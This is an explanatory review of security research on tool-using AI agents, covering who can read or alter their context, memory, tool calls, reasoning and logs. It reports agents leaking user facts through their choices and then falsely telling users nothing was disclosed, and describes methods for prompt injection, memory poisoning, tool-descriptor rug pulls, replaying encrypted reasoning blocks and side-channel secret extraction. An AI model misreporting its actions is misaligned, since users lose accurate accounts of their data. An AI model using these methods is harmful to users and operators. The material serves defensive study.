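# Adversaries who can read or write the intermediate state of tool-using agents

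## What is an agent's intermediate state, and who can read or write it?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool to call, such as a web search or a file editor, and reads what the tool returns, until it has finished a task. Its intermediate state is the material it accumulates as it works and that its later steps depend on, including tool results, documents, notes and its own reasoning. Much of this material is stored outside the model, on disks and servers that other people run or can write to. Someone who can read it may learn things the user never meant to share, and changing it may alter what the agent does next.

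The subject grew out of work on prompt injection, a weakness named in 2022, in which text that a developer supplied as data steers the model. Prompt injection can do more harm in agents because they act as well as write. Many agents connect to outside tool servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a single task can pass through several companies' machines.

### The agent loop

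*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, often called a harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

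The model keeps nothing between these requests, so at each step the harness has to resend the earlier text the model needs. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI offers an option that saves the client from resending the history, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to support customers who want OpenAI to retain no data.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, write the rule compactly:

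c_k = c_(k-1) ⊕ τ_k

Here c_k is the context (the text the model sees) after step k, τ_k is the newest turn, including its tool call and result, and ⊕ means "append". The starting context contains the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptors, which describe what each tool does and how to call it. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its reasoning, tool calls and results in one task.

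Under this rule, a sentence that enters the context at step two stays there for every later step. The rule also makes the stored text the agent's only record of earlier steps, so if someone edits that text before the harness sends it again, the model has nothing to compare it with.

A context has a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it, a step called compaction. Many agents also have a memory that outlives the task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the next action as depending on the user's prompt, the trajectory so far, and a memory that persists across tasks and sessions.

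### One task and the state it creates

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to answer an email from a supplier asking whether it will owe a penalty for a late delivery. The assistant uses a mail tool to fetch the message. It searches the company's contracts for the supplier's name, gets a few hits and opens the supplier's contract. It works out that penalties start after ten days, copies the clause and the delivery dates into a scratch file, and drafts a reply. It also saves a memory entry recording the ten-day grace period for next time. The manager checks the draft and sends it.

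Even though the task ran normally, it left copies of business information in many places. The table shows a typical arrangement, though products differ.

| Piece of state | In the supplier task | Where it sits | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptors | Texts explaining the mail and contract tools | On the tool server, with a copy in the context | The tool's operator can rewrite them |
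| Tool arguments | The supplier's name and the search terms | In the context, the transcript and the tool server's records | The tool's operator, any gateway on the route, and anyone who can open the transcript |
| Tool results | The email text and the list of matching contracts | In the context and the transcript | The tool's operator controls what comes back; the supplier wrote the email |
| Retrieved documents | The contract | In the company's document store, with a copy in the context | Everyone with rights to the store |
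| Reasoning | The working that leads to "ten days" | With the model provider, and often on the client as a block of data | The provider; whoever holds the client's files, though some providers encrypt the block |
| Scratch notes | The copied clause and dates | In a temporary folder on the machine that runs the agent | The user, administrators, and programs under the same account |
| Memory entries | The ten-day grace period | In storage that the application's operator runs | The operator, the agent, and colleagues if the memory is shared |
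| Logs | A record of most of the above | On the user's disk, at the provider and at any gateway | Whoever controls each of those places |

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on the user's disk, including file contents and command output. The transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If a command prints a password, the password goes into the transcript. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. It keeps scratch files in a separate temporary directory for as long as the session's transcript exists. The automatic clean-up does not delete saved memory files.

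The provider may keep a second copy, so wiping an organisation's laptops does not necessarily delete the record. For commercial users of Claude Code, Anthropic's standard retention period is also 30 days, with a zero-retention option for some enterprise customers.

With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model only requests file operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage that the developer controls. The model checks its memory directory before it starts a task, so an entry from last month can enter the context before any other work begins. Some memories also have several contributors. When Claude works in a team's chat channels, its notes from public channels are shared across the whole workspace. If the purchasing assistant worked this way, a remark in one department's channel could shape a reply that another department sends.

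*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking an agent's stored state, treats tool descriptors, long-term instructions, the transcript and the agent's own notes as state. It excludes build outputs and log files, which other programs rewrite all the time. But if the agent opens one of these files, the file's contents join the transcript as a tool result and so become part of the state.

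### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Three security properties describe what can go wrong with any row of the table.

Confidentiality concerns who can read the state. In the supplier task, the manager and the assistant should see the contract's prices, but nobody outside the company should. The search terms need care too, because the search tool's operator can learn of a dispute from a query that pairs a supplier's name with "late delivery", even without seeing the contract.

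Integrity concerns who can change the state. If someone edits the scratch file so that penalties start after thirty days, the assistant will draft a confident but wrong reply. Siu and colleagues also apply the word to the agent's conduct, so an agent that carries out commands for an unauthorised party has suffered an integrity violation too. This kind of violation can occur even when the data is unaltered. For example, an email may arrive exactly as the supplier wrote it and still lead the assistant to do something the manager never asked for.

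Freshness means that the state is the latest version. Suppose the parties amend the contract in June to cut the grace period to five days, and the assistant updates its memory. If someone then restores May's memory file, the assistant goes back to ten days. A scan for suspicious content would find nothing, because every word in the restored file is genuine. Security researchers call this a rollback, the replacement of current state with an older version that was once valid. Freshness can also fail without an adversary, when nobody updates the note after the amendment.

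### Four kinds of access

Published attacks differ widely in what they require of the attacker, so a success rate means little unless those requirements are stated. Researchers mostly assume four kinds of access.

A passive observer reads the intermediate state without changing it. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models observers who do their assigned job but keep the tool calls they handle and draw inferences from them. How much they see depends on which calls they handle. The contract search server sees only the searches, whereas a gateway that relays all of the assistant's calls sees the whole sequence and can link one task to the next if the user's identity stays the same.

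An author of content writes something the agent will later read. The supplier has this access, and so does any stranger who can email the manager. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker, who places text in a web page, email, document or tool result and then disappears. This attacker cannot open the agent's memory files or alter the software that runs the agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sets similar limits and excludes anyone who can modify memory directly. Of the four kinds of access, this is the easiest to get, since the assistant's job includes receiving messages from outsiders.

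A tool's operator can both read and write, but only through that tool. It receives every argument the agent sends to the tool, composes every result, and supplies the descriptor the agent uses to plan. The operator can also change the tool later. Bolin notes that an MCP server can alter its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, and that Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do on the user's machine, does not cover tools from MCP servers. In a "rug pull", an operator wins approval with a harmless descriptor and then replaces it with a malicious one. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes a related real-world case, in which the email package postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases before one added line began copying every outgoing message to an attacker. The package had reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

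Some adversaries can access an agent's stored files or database directly. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) lists ways to gain this access: a compromised plugin with permission to write to memory, a store shared by several users or agents, or an insider at the company that runs the memory system. The paper assumes an attacker who can add entries but cannot read earlier ones or watch the agent work, so write access does not always include read access. Jin and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, who can read and modify any unencrypted state outside a hardware-protected zone. Encrypting and authenticating files helps protect them from undetected editing, but this adversary can still delete them or replace them with an older copy.

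One party may have several kinds of access at once. For example, a supplier that writes emails may also run an order-tracking tool, though the manager may think of it only as a correspondent.

### In-band and out-of-band attacks

Attacks also differ in the route they take. An in-band attack arrives through the agent's normal inputs, such as a web page, a tool result, or a misleading sentence in the supplier's email. An out-of-band attack changes the stored state directly, outside the agent's normal operation, as when an intruder edits the memory file overnight.

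The attacker's route determines what a defender can detect. After an overnight edit, the file no longer matches what the agent last wrote, and a trustworthy record kept elsewhere would expose the difference. An in-band attack may leave no mismatch. If the email leads the assistant to save a false note, the note is authentic, because the expected program wrote it at the expected time. This is memory poisoning, which means planting content in persistent memory to influence later tasks, and content authors can do it without direct access to the storage.

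Some cases are hard to assign to either category. Jin and colleagues class the rug pull as out-of-band because the agent is planning with a descriptor that its user never approved. But the new descriptor arrives over the ordinary connection to the tool server, and an agent that fetches its tool list afresh each time receives it in normal operation.

### Data, instructions and the confused deputy

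In-band attacks work because a language model has no built-in boundary between material to process and instructions to follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents separately so that the database engine can never interpret them as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from a single sequence that contains both the manager's request and the supplier's email.

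Developers tag each stretch of text with a role such as system, user or tool, and train models to give tool text less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. On real conversations, the classifiers sorted text by the role it sounded like, even when the tag contradicted it. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The tags evidently have some influence, but they are not a security boundary.

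Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content the agent reads while working, rather than in the user's request. Wen and colleagues identify it by whether the agent's trajectory diverges from the one it would have produced with clean inputs. The agent may call the wrong tool, as when it forwards a file nobody asked for, or pass the wrong data to the right tool, as when it puts a wrong date in the reply. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that treat any prompt inside data as an attack. The supplier task supports their objection, because the email asks whether a penalty applies and the agent's job is to answer. Siu and colleagues instead count an injection only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition is more faithful to what users want, but much harder to check automatically, because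 somebody has to judge what the task includes.

This kind of failure had a name in computer security long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, let each user name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch, according to UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

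The purchasing assistant is in much the same position. It has the manager's permission to open every supplier's contract and to write to anyone. If an email leads it to quote a competitor's prices in its reply, every access check passes, since the manager may read those contracts and send that email. Lotfi and Karim point out that checking privileges tool by tool cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from combining permitted actions. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully repair them. The resulting advice is to limit the damage with deterministic software that restricts what the system can do, whatever text the model has read.

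### Attack success rate

Papers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The goal and the denominator vary from paper to paper. Duan and colleagues measure the share of a user's personal attributes that an observer infers correctly, and a guesser who sees no tool calls already scores well above zero on this measure. Jin and colleagues count the trials, out of ten, in which the targeted content reached the adversary. Ten trials give an imprecise estimate, since five successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

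Repeated chances also raise the measured success rate of attacks through stored state. Xu and colleagues report the share of attack tasks that succeed, but they give same-session attacks one chance and attacks through stored state five later rounds. An attack through stored state counts as a success if the harmful action occurs in any of those rounds. When instructions are planted in the scheduled-task file of an agent running the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, the success rate is 83.3% by this measure, compared with 70.0% to 76.7% in single rounds.

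The timing of the attack can change the success rate even more. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on tasks with a trajectory length of four. Injected text succeeded in 60.53% of cases when it first appeared in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and none in the fourth. Part of this decline follows directly from the append rule, since text that arrives late has few steps left to influence.

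## What do tool calls, reasoning and logs reveal to someone who reads them?

A passive reader changes nothing, so the task runs normally and the user has no sign that anyone is watching. In the supplier example, the reader might run the contract search service, own a website that the assistant visits, or belong to the team that debugs the assistant. Researchers have measured what such readers can learn from an agent's tool calls, the options it picks, its reasoning and its logs. Some used only encrypted network traffic.

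### Tool arguments and results

Agents often send tools more information than they need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's full name and address to the weather service. The service needs only the city, and the extra details let its operator guess that the user has cancer. Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks that involved personal information. With an ordinary system prompt, 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. Explicit privacy instructions cut the rate from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

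*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, found unfiltered sensitive data in tool inputs in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. The same models leaked almost nothing in their answers to the user, so checking those answers would not catch the leaks in tool inputs.

A reader can also infer facts that aren't stated in any call. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, PrivacyTrace, to measure this. They generated 1,000 synthetic people to match population statistics, each with 17 known attributes such as citizenship and religious belief. They created four tasks for each person, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model played the user, and an agent did the tasks with real MCP tools from 25 servers, producing 4,000 trajectories and 67,950 tool calls. The researchers then gave a second model the tool-call records, without the conversation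 or the agent's reasoning, and had it predict all 17 attributes.

| What the observer had | Attributes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The list of attributes only (guessing) | 17.97% |
| Tool descriptions and the order of calls in one task | 14.53% |
| The same, plus returned results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus arguments instead of results | 27.71% |
| Everything in one task | 26.25% |
| Only the calls that reached one server | 24.24% |
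| Everything in four linked tasks, one per domain | 32.77% |

Tool-call arguments revealed the most. Seeing the returned results as well did not help the observer, perhaps because results also list options unrelated to the user. Even an observer who saw only the calls to a single server did better than guessing. The choice of attacking model made little difference: four models scored between 25.29% and 28.32%. The default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost a little over one cent per trace.

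A gain of about eight points is small for one user. Guessing gets about 3.1 of the 17 attributes right on average, a single task raises this to about 4.5, and four linked tasks raise it to about 5.6. The observer doesn't know which predictions are correct. When the researchers had the model first select the attributes that the trace seemed to support, it chose about three of the 17 and got 45.9% of those right. Anyone who acted on a single profile would often be wrong about the person. The gain is more useful to a company that profiles thousands of users, since it can profit from being right more often than chance. The average also obscures differences between users, since one person's searches may clearly indicate an illness while another's reveal nothing.

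Only 35 of 16,000 predictions of exact identifiers (names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers) were correct, and 34 of those were names. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers deliberately kept identifiers out of the tasks, and an operator whose customers log in already knows who they are. The success rate on the other 13 attributes was about 34%. All of these figures come from synthetic people, and the model that wrote their tasks was given their profiles, so real users may reveal more or less.

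### The agent's visible choices

An agent's choices can reveal a fact that the agent never writes down. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learn something on one website and then act on another. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union and then register them for a community event. The event site lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or through none, and every option completes the registration. If the agent registers through the union, the event site's operator can learn of the user's membership from the site's own access log. Agents that had read the user's affiliation picked the matching route in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had told them not to reveal personal details to any website.

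The benchmark has 100 tasks in 20 scenarios, and the researchers ran six models through 9,760 sessions. Agents that held a private fact chose the option matching it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the same option in only 1.2% of sessions in which they held a different fact, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result. The neutral option was always available, and agents that had never visited the first site chose it 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that held a fact.

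In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted before it reached the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it then revealed the fact in 56.7% of them. The rate in the remaining sessions works out at 62.1%, so the reminder made little difference. The agents seem to have thought that they could disclose a fact only by stating it. One model, Claude, opened the guide for a specific subscription plan and told the user that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked, the agent's final message falsely told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

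How much agents leaked depended heavily on the kind of fact. Knowing the user's bank or health provider raised the rate of matching choices by less than three percentage points over the baseline. The average increase was 83 points for personal attributes, account settings and ties to particular items, a group that includes occupation and subscription tier. Agents also leaked less when they could do the first task without the fact, mainly because they were then less likely to write it into their notes.

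Shahriar and colleagues built simple websites that offered an option for every possible value of the secret. Real sites may do this less often, and an agent that clears its context between sites may behave differently. But any site operator can offer such options and read the log, so the attack needs no special access or malicious text.

### Encrypted network traffic

Even without seeing any content, an internet provider or an office firewall can record the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets, and often the domain names that a machine contacts. Agents produce recognisable traffic patterns because searching the web, generating an image and running code take different amounts of time and return different amounts of data.

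Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier on traffic from 50 agents, and it identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used, allowing three guesses among 12 broad occupational groups. Random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The method succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. When tested on the usage preferences of 49 real participants, it succeeded 69.1% of the time.

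Running an agent at home or in the office can make this exposure worse, because the agent's browsing goes through the user's own connection. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied web research agents that visit 70 to 140 domains per query. A model given only the domains and the timing of the visits reconstructed prompts that kept over 73% of the original's function and subject knowledge, by the researchers' own measure. Over several sessions, it recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack assumes that domain names are visible and that the user has no VPN or similar protection. Defences that added decoy searches or steered the agent to fewer sites made the attack 29% less effective on average.

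Traffic can also reveal what type of task a team of agents is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, distinguished ten types of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Every agent in that test ran the same small model, and the classifier had already seen examples of all ten types, so accuracy on an open network would probably be lower. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers ways to find unapproved agents in companies, traffic analysis requires capturing traffic on the right path and training a separate model for each agent and provider, and the results are still only probabilistic.

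These results don't conflict with PrivacyTrace, where inferring personal attributes from the order of calls did worse than guessing. Packet timing helps an eavesdropper recognise a service or a type of task, which reveals a personal attribute only if the service itself suggests one, as a medical diagnosis agent does. In the supplier example, an eavesdropper might work out that the company uses a contract-review agent, but would not learn the penalty terms.

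### Readable reasoning

The concern that a model's reasoning is neither internal nor safe goes back to *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). Developers have often assumed that it is safe because it is internal. The researchers gave models a synthetic user's profile, a scenario such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one item from the profile. They also told the models to use placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5.37%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained real private data. In most of these leaks, the model simply recalled the data. For example, when asked for the user's age, it wrote down the age before considering whether to share it.

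When the researchers lengthened the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. A developer who tested only the answers would see an improvement and miss the increase in exposed data. On average, 5.55% of outputs also included parts of the reasoning in the answer. Replacing private values in the reasoning before the model answered improved privacy by about three points but reduced usefulness by about eight.

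Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial providers do not show raw reasoning, and most of their tests were single questions. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to real agent use. In its example, an agent preparing an expense report sees a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. No single item shows that the user is looking for another job, but together they suggest it, and the agent puts that conclusion in a report that goes to the user's manager.

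They built 1,000 tasks on this pattern. In each, a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining two or more tool results, and the task can be completed without stating it. Four models with readable reasoning produced 4,000 reasoning traces, each paired with a final answer. The conclusion appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855 pairs, only in the trace in 440, only in the answer in 402, and in neither in 303. Of the 743 answers that omitted the conclusion, 440 (59%) had a trace that revealed it to anyone with access. The researchers designed every task to make the inference possible, so these figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

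Where a provider encrypts the reasoning it returns, the encrypted blocks may also contain secrets from the task.

### Retained logs

Logs gather all of this material in one place. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes logs that record every model call, tool call, memory access and decision for use in debugging, audits and incident investigations. One log may hold calls that went to a dozen separate operators, and engineers, auditors and contractors who had no part in the task may open it months later. Such a reader can link several tasks, like the best-placed observer in PrivacyTrace, and may also see the reasoning. *AgentLeak* found more sensitive data in logs than in tool inputs, because models wrote about details that they then left out of those inputs.

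Agents also copy secrets as they work. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of coding agents, analyzes five months of one developer's sessions. Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts a person had written, and the rest were the agents' own messages and tool arguments. A stricter search found 208 matches but only five distinct keys, so the agents had repeated the same few secrets many times.

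An attacker who at first could only read old logs from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ended up able to change software that other people install. Foma (2026) summarises the company's incident update of November 2026. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks, and used it to copy a shared store of coding-agent traces that Cursor had permission to use for training. A small number of the traces, affecting less than 0.01% of customers, contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's online tools and then its internal systems, and finally placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension on a server that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users could have received it in about eleven hours.

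Foma also describes a flaw in Hermes, an open-source agent. When a request failed, Hermes saved a copy of it, including the authorising key. Its export function left out session transcripts and other files known to be sensitive, but included these copies. Other exposures involved no known attacker. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, reported on "PixelLeak", a set of openly accessible screenshots made by AI agents. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) described an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai, containing more than 144,000 chat logs. Those were chats rather than agent logs, and the investigators confirmed no malicious access.

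Removing identifiers from a log before sharing it can make faults harder to repair and still leave people identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied logs from synthetic workflows with faults such as an agent returning the wrong customer's records. A program that read the full log could repair all 210 faulty runs. After pattern-based redaction of emails and similar identifiers, it could repair only 140, because it could no longer compare the customer requested with the customer returned. An attacker could still single out the requested customer in 225 of 240 runs, mostly from encoded or unlabelled identifiers that the redaction had missed.

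Two other methods did better. The exporter can state whether the records belong to the requested customer without naming anyone, or it can replace each identity with a pseudonym that stays the same within one run. Both methods preserved all 210 repairs, and the identifier-matching attack identified nobody. But the logs still contained row counts, so an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of 240 runs. Removing certain counts from the first method's exports stopped this attack without affecting the repairs.

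Filtering a record before saving it avoids leaving a raw copy for someone to find. *Soei* does this, and its filtered record of the developer's five months contained no matches for the credential patterns. Hermes now masks the authorisation key before writing the file.

### Sending less data to tools

Filtering logs does nothing about the operator who receives the original call. ToolMinimize, the program that Li and Xu built, sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites arguments before they leave. It looks for private details, checks the tool's input specification to see which fields are necessary, and then deletes a detail, makes it less precise, replaces it with a dummy value or shortens it. To measure the exposure, they add up a cost for each detail p that the program finds in a call:

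PC = Σ S(p) × E × N(p)

S is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, so the call's total is 10. After the program replaces them with "New York, NY", the total is zero.

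Across 307 calls from three models, the rewriting reduced this measure by 81.2% to 92.0%, with a median delay of under two milliseconds. The reduction was 79.0% for input specifications that came from 25 real MCP servers and had no notes on what each tool needs. The basic version cannot remove unneeded details from the body of an email because it treats the whole field as necessary. An optional step uses a language model to identify which details the task requires. This step raised the reduction to between 85.1% and 95.6% but added about 800 milliseconds per call.

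The score covers only the details that the program detects. Its basic pattern matching found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and emails, and adding a name-recognition tool raised this to 73.9%. The identifiers it missed went out unchanged and did not count against the score. The score also does not measure how much an observer could still infer. Duan and colleagues suggest reducing the content of tool calls as a defence against profiling, but did not test it.

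All the rewritten calls in the live test remained valid in form, but a valid call may still fail to do its job. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map tasks in which the program had removed addresses that the service needed. If the destination is a clinic, the map service has to know roughly where the clinic is, and the program can safely reveal no more than the neighbourhood without asking the user.

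Rewriting arguments also doesn't change the agent's choices, which can themselves reveal information. An agent that registers its user through the union reveals the user's link to the union, even if it sends no unnecessary data. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents consider what an action would reveal before taking it, and choose the general option when it completes the task equally well.

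## Does encrypting a model's reasoning protect it?

Readable reasoning often contains private data, but an agent can't discard it between steps, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypt the reasoning and return it to the client, which sends it back with the next request. Anyone who opens a log sees only a long string of random-looking characters. In 2026, researchers found that the encrypted reasoning was less well protected than it appeared.

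### Why the client holds the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. When it calls a tool, it stops partway through a response and needs the earlier working when the result arrives. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* requires the client to return each reasoning block complete and unmodified with the tool's result. Google's *Thought signatures* sets a similar rule, and Gemini 3 models return an error if the client leaves the block out during a tool call.

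A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but each request would then depend on a record of the previous one. A stateless service keeps no such record, which saves storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data. OpenAI always keeps response storage off for customers on its Zero Data Retention option. It offers encrypted reasoning to developers who can't rely on server-side storage, as it explains in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

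Providers also have commercial reasons to hide the text. Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and this works better with the full reasoning than with the final answers. The reasoning may also include harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. Users of Claude can see at most a summary written by a different model.

### What authenticated encryption proves

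Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the secret key can read it, but by itself it doesn't prevent anyone from altering the scrambled text. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that the provider computes from the text with a secret key. When the encrypted text comes back, the provider checks the tag and rejects the text if it has changed. An attacker without the key can't compute a valid tag for an altered text.

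In symbols, the provider seals the reasoning P with its key K:

(C, T) = Seal(K, N, A, P)

C is the scrambled text, T is the tag, and N is a number the provider uses only once with that key. A is unencrypted extra information that the tag covers, such as the name of the model. To open the block, the provider computes Open(K, N, A, C, T). This returns P if everything matches and an error otherwise.

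The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, inferred that OpenAI and Anthropic use a scheme of this kind. The blocks grew when the model thought for longer, and any change to the encrypted data produced an error. But both providers accepted old, unaltered blocks, even out of order, in another session or from a different account. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while Anthropic was stricter about this.

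Suppose the purchasing assistant handles two suppliers in separate conversations. In one, it reasons that penalties start after ten days, and the provider returns that reasoning as a block. The other supplier's contract sets the limit at five days. If someone moves the block into the second conversation, the tag still matches, because the block and the provider's key are the same. The check proves that the provider's system produced the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text concerns this contract.

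The provider can prevent this by including a conversation identifier in A. When the block appears in the second conversation, the provider supplies that conversation's identifier, so the tag doesn't match and the block fails to open. A replay is the reuse of a genuine message in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Rolling back a stored file is a related problem, since the restored file is also genuine.

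Blocks worked across accounts, so Matthew Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. But a provider may accept a block that then has no obvious effect on the model, as happened in most of the tests. In one test, a social security number from the original session appeared in a new session under a different account. When the original instructions told the model to keep the information private, it mostly did, even after the replay. The May findings therefore showed that blocks could be moved between accounts, but not that an attacker could reliably read them.

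### Length and timing

Encryption hides what a text contains but usually not how long it is. An observer can infer from a long block that the model did a lot of work, and if the amount of work depends on a secret, the observer also learns something about the secret. Engineers call this a side channel, which means information leaked through a measurable by-product of a computation. The packet sizes and delays that identify agents on a network are another example.

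Matthew Green tested this with an eight-bit secret that the model had instructions never to reveal. The task required much more reasoning when a bit was 1 than when it was 0. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit, the amount of reasoning indicated the value without the model stating it. Response times gave a very similar signal, so an attacker could use this side channel through an ordinary chat window, without access to the encrypted block.

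The test was artificial, and an attempt to recover the providers' own hidden instructions failed. Neither provider's models appeared to have such instructions when developers called them directly, although the models readily produced fabricated ones. The risk is greater for an application that puts a customer's confidential data in its instructions, because those instructions contain real secrets that could be recovered.

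Better encryption would not hide how much a model reasons. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but the response time would still vary, and so would the bill, since customers pay for each token of reasoning. Matthew Green suggests that models might have to apply a policy check before they reason about a secret, but notes that the check itself often requires reasoning.

Matthew Green reported both problems to the providers before publishing. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or side channels but said it might add a developer warning to its documentation. Green accepted that decision but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, even without a known exploit.

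### What researchers found in public logs

A way to do this appeared within about two months. In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and found that an ordinary customer could recover the hidden text of reasoning blocks, including blocks from other people's sessions.

The researchers then measured how much private information people had already published without knowing it. Developers often share agent logs so that others can reproduce their work. The researchers collected 6,708 of these logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data, and recovered text from 315,320 reasoning blocks. They used a language model to flag private information in the recovered text.

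Only 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%, contained anything sensitive. But the average trajectory had about 47 blocks, and 328 trajectories (4.9%) leaked at least one sensitive item. Real user sessions yielded 62 distinct API keys, which let software log in to a service, along with 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. The 4.9% doesn't estimate the rate among ordinary users, because the full collection mixes these sessions with benchmark runs. Private logs could well contain more, since people tend to publish less sensitive work.

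The researchers found 704 sensitive items in the reasoning from real user sessions. Of these, 640 (about 91%) also appeared in the visible chat, so anyone with the log could read them without the encrypted blocks. The other 64 did not appear in the visible chat and are harder for a user to deal with, because the model may have drawn them from its memory, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text and left the copy in the encrypted block.

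Cleaning up a log can create such copies. When a user asks an agent to remove sensitive data from a session, the model rereads the history and often lists the values it has to remove in its reasoning. The visible result may then be clean while the block lists the user's keys. The provider's summary doesn't reliably show what the block contains. The recovered reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries, and some summaries described it inaccurately. For one mathematics problem, the summary showed orderly working, but the recovered text stated an answer before attempting a solution.

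The provider keeps the original reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues could not check their recovered text word for word. Instead, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported, using 120 programming problems for each model. According to their online summary, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts came within 5% of the original length. Texts of the same length can still differ in wording, so individual items could be wrong, but the decoder is unlikely to have invented most of the text.

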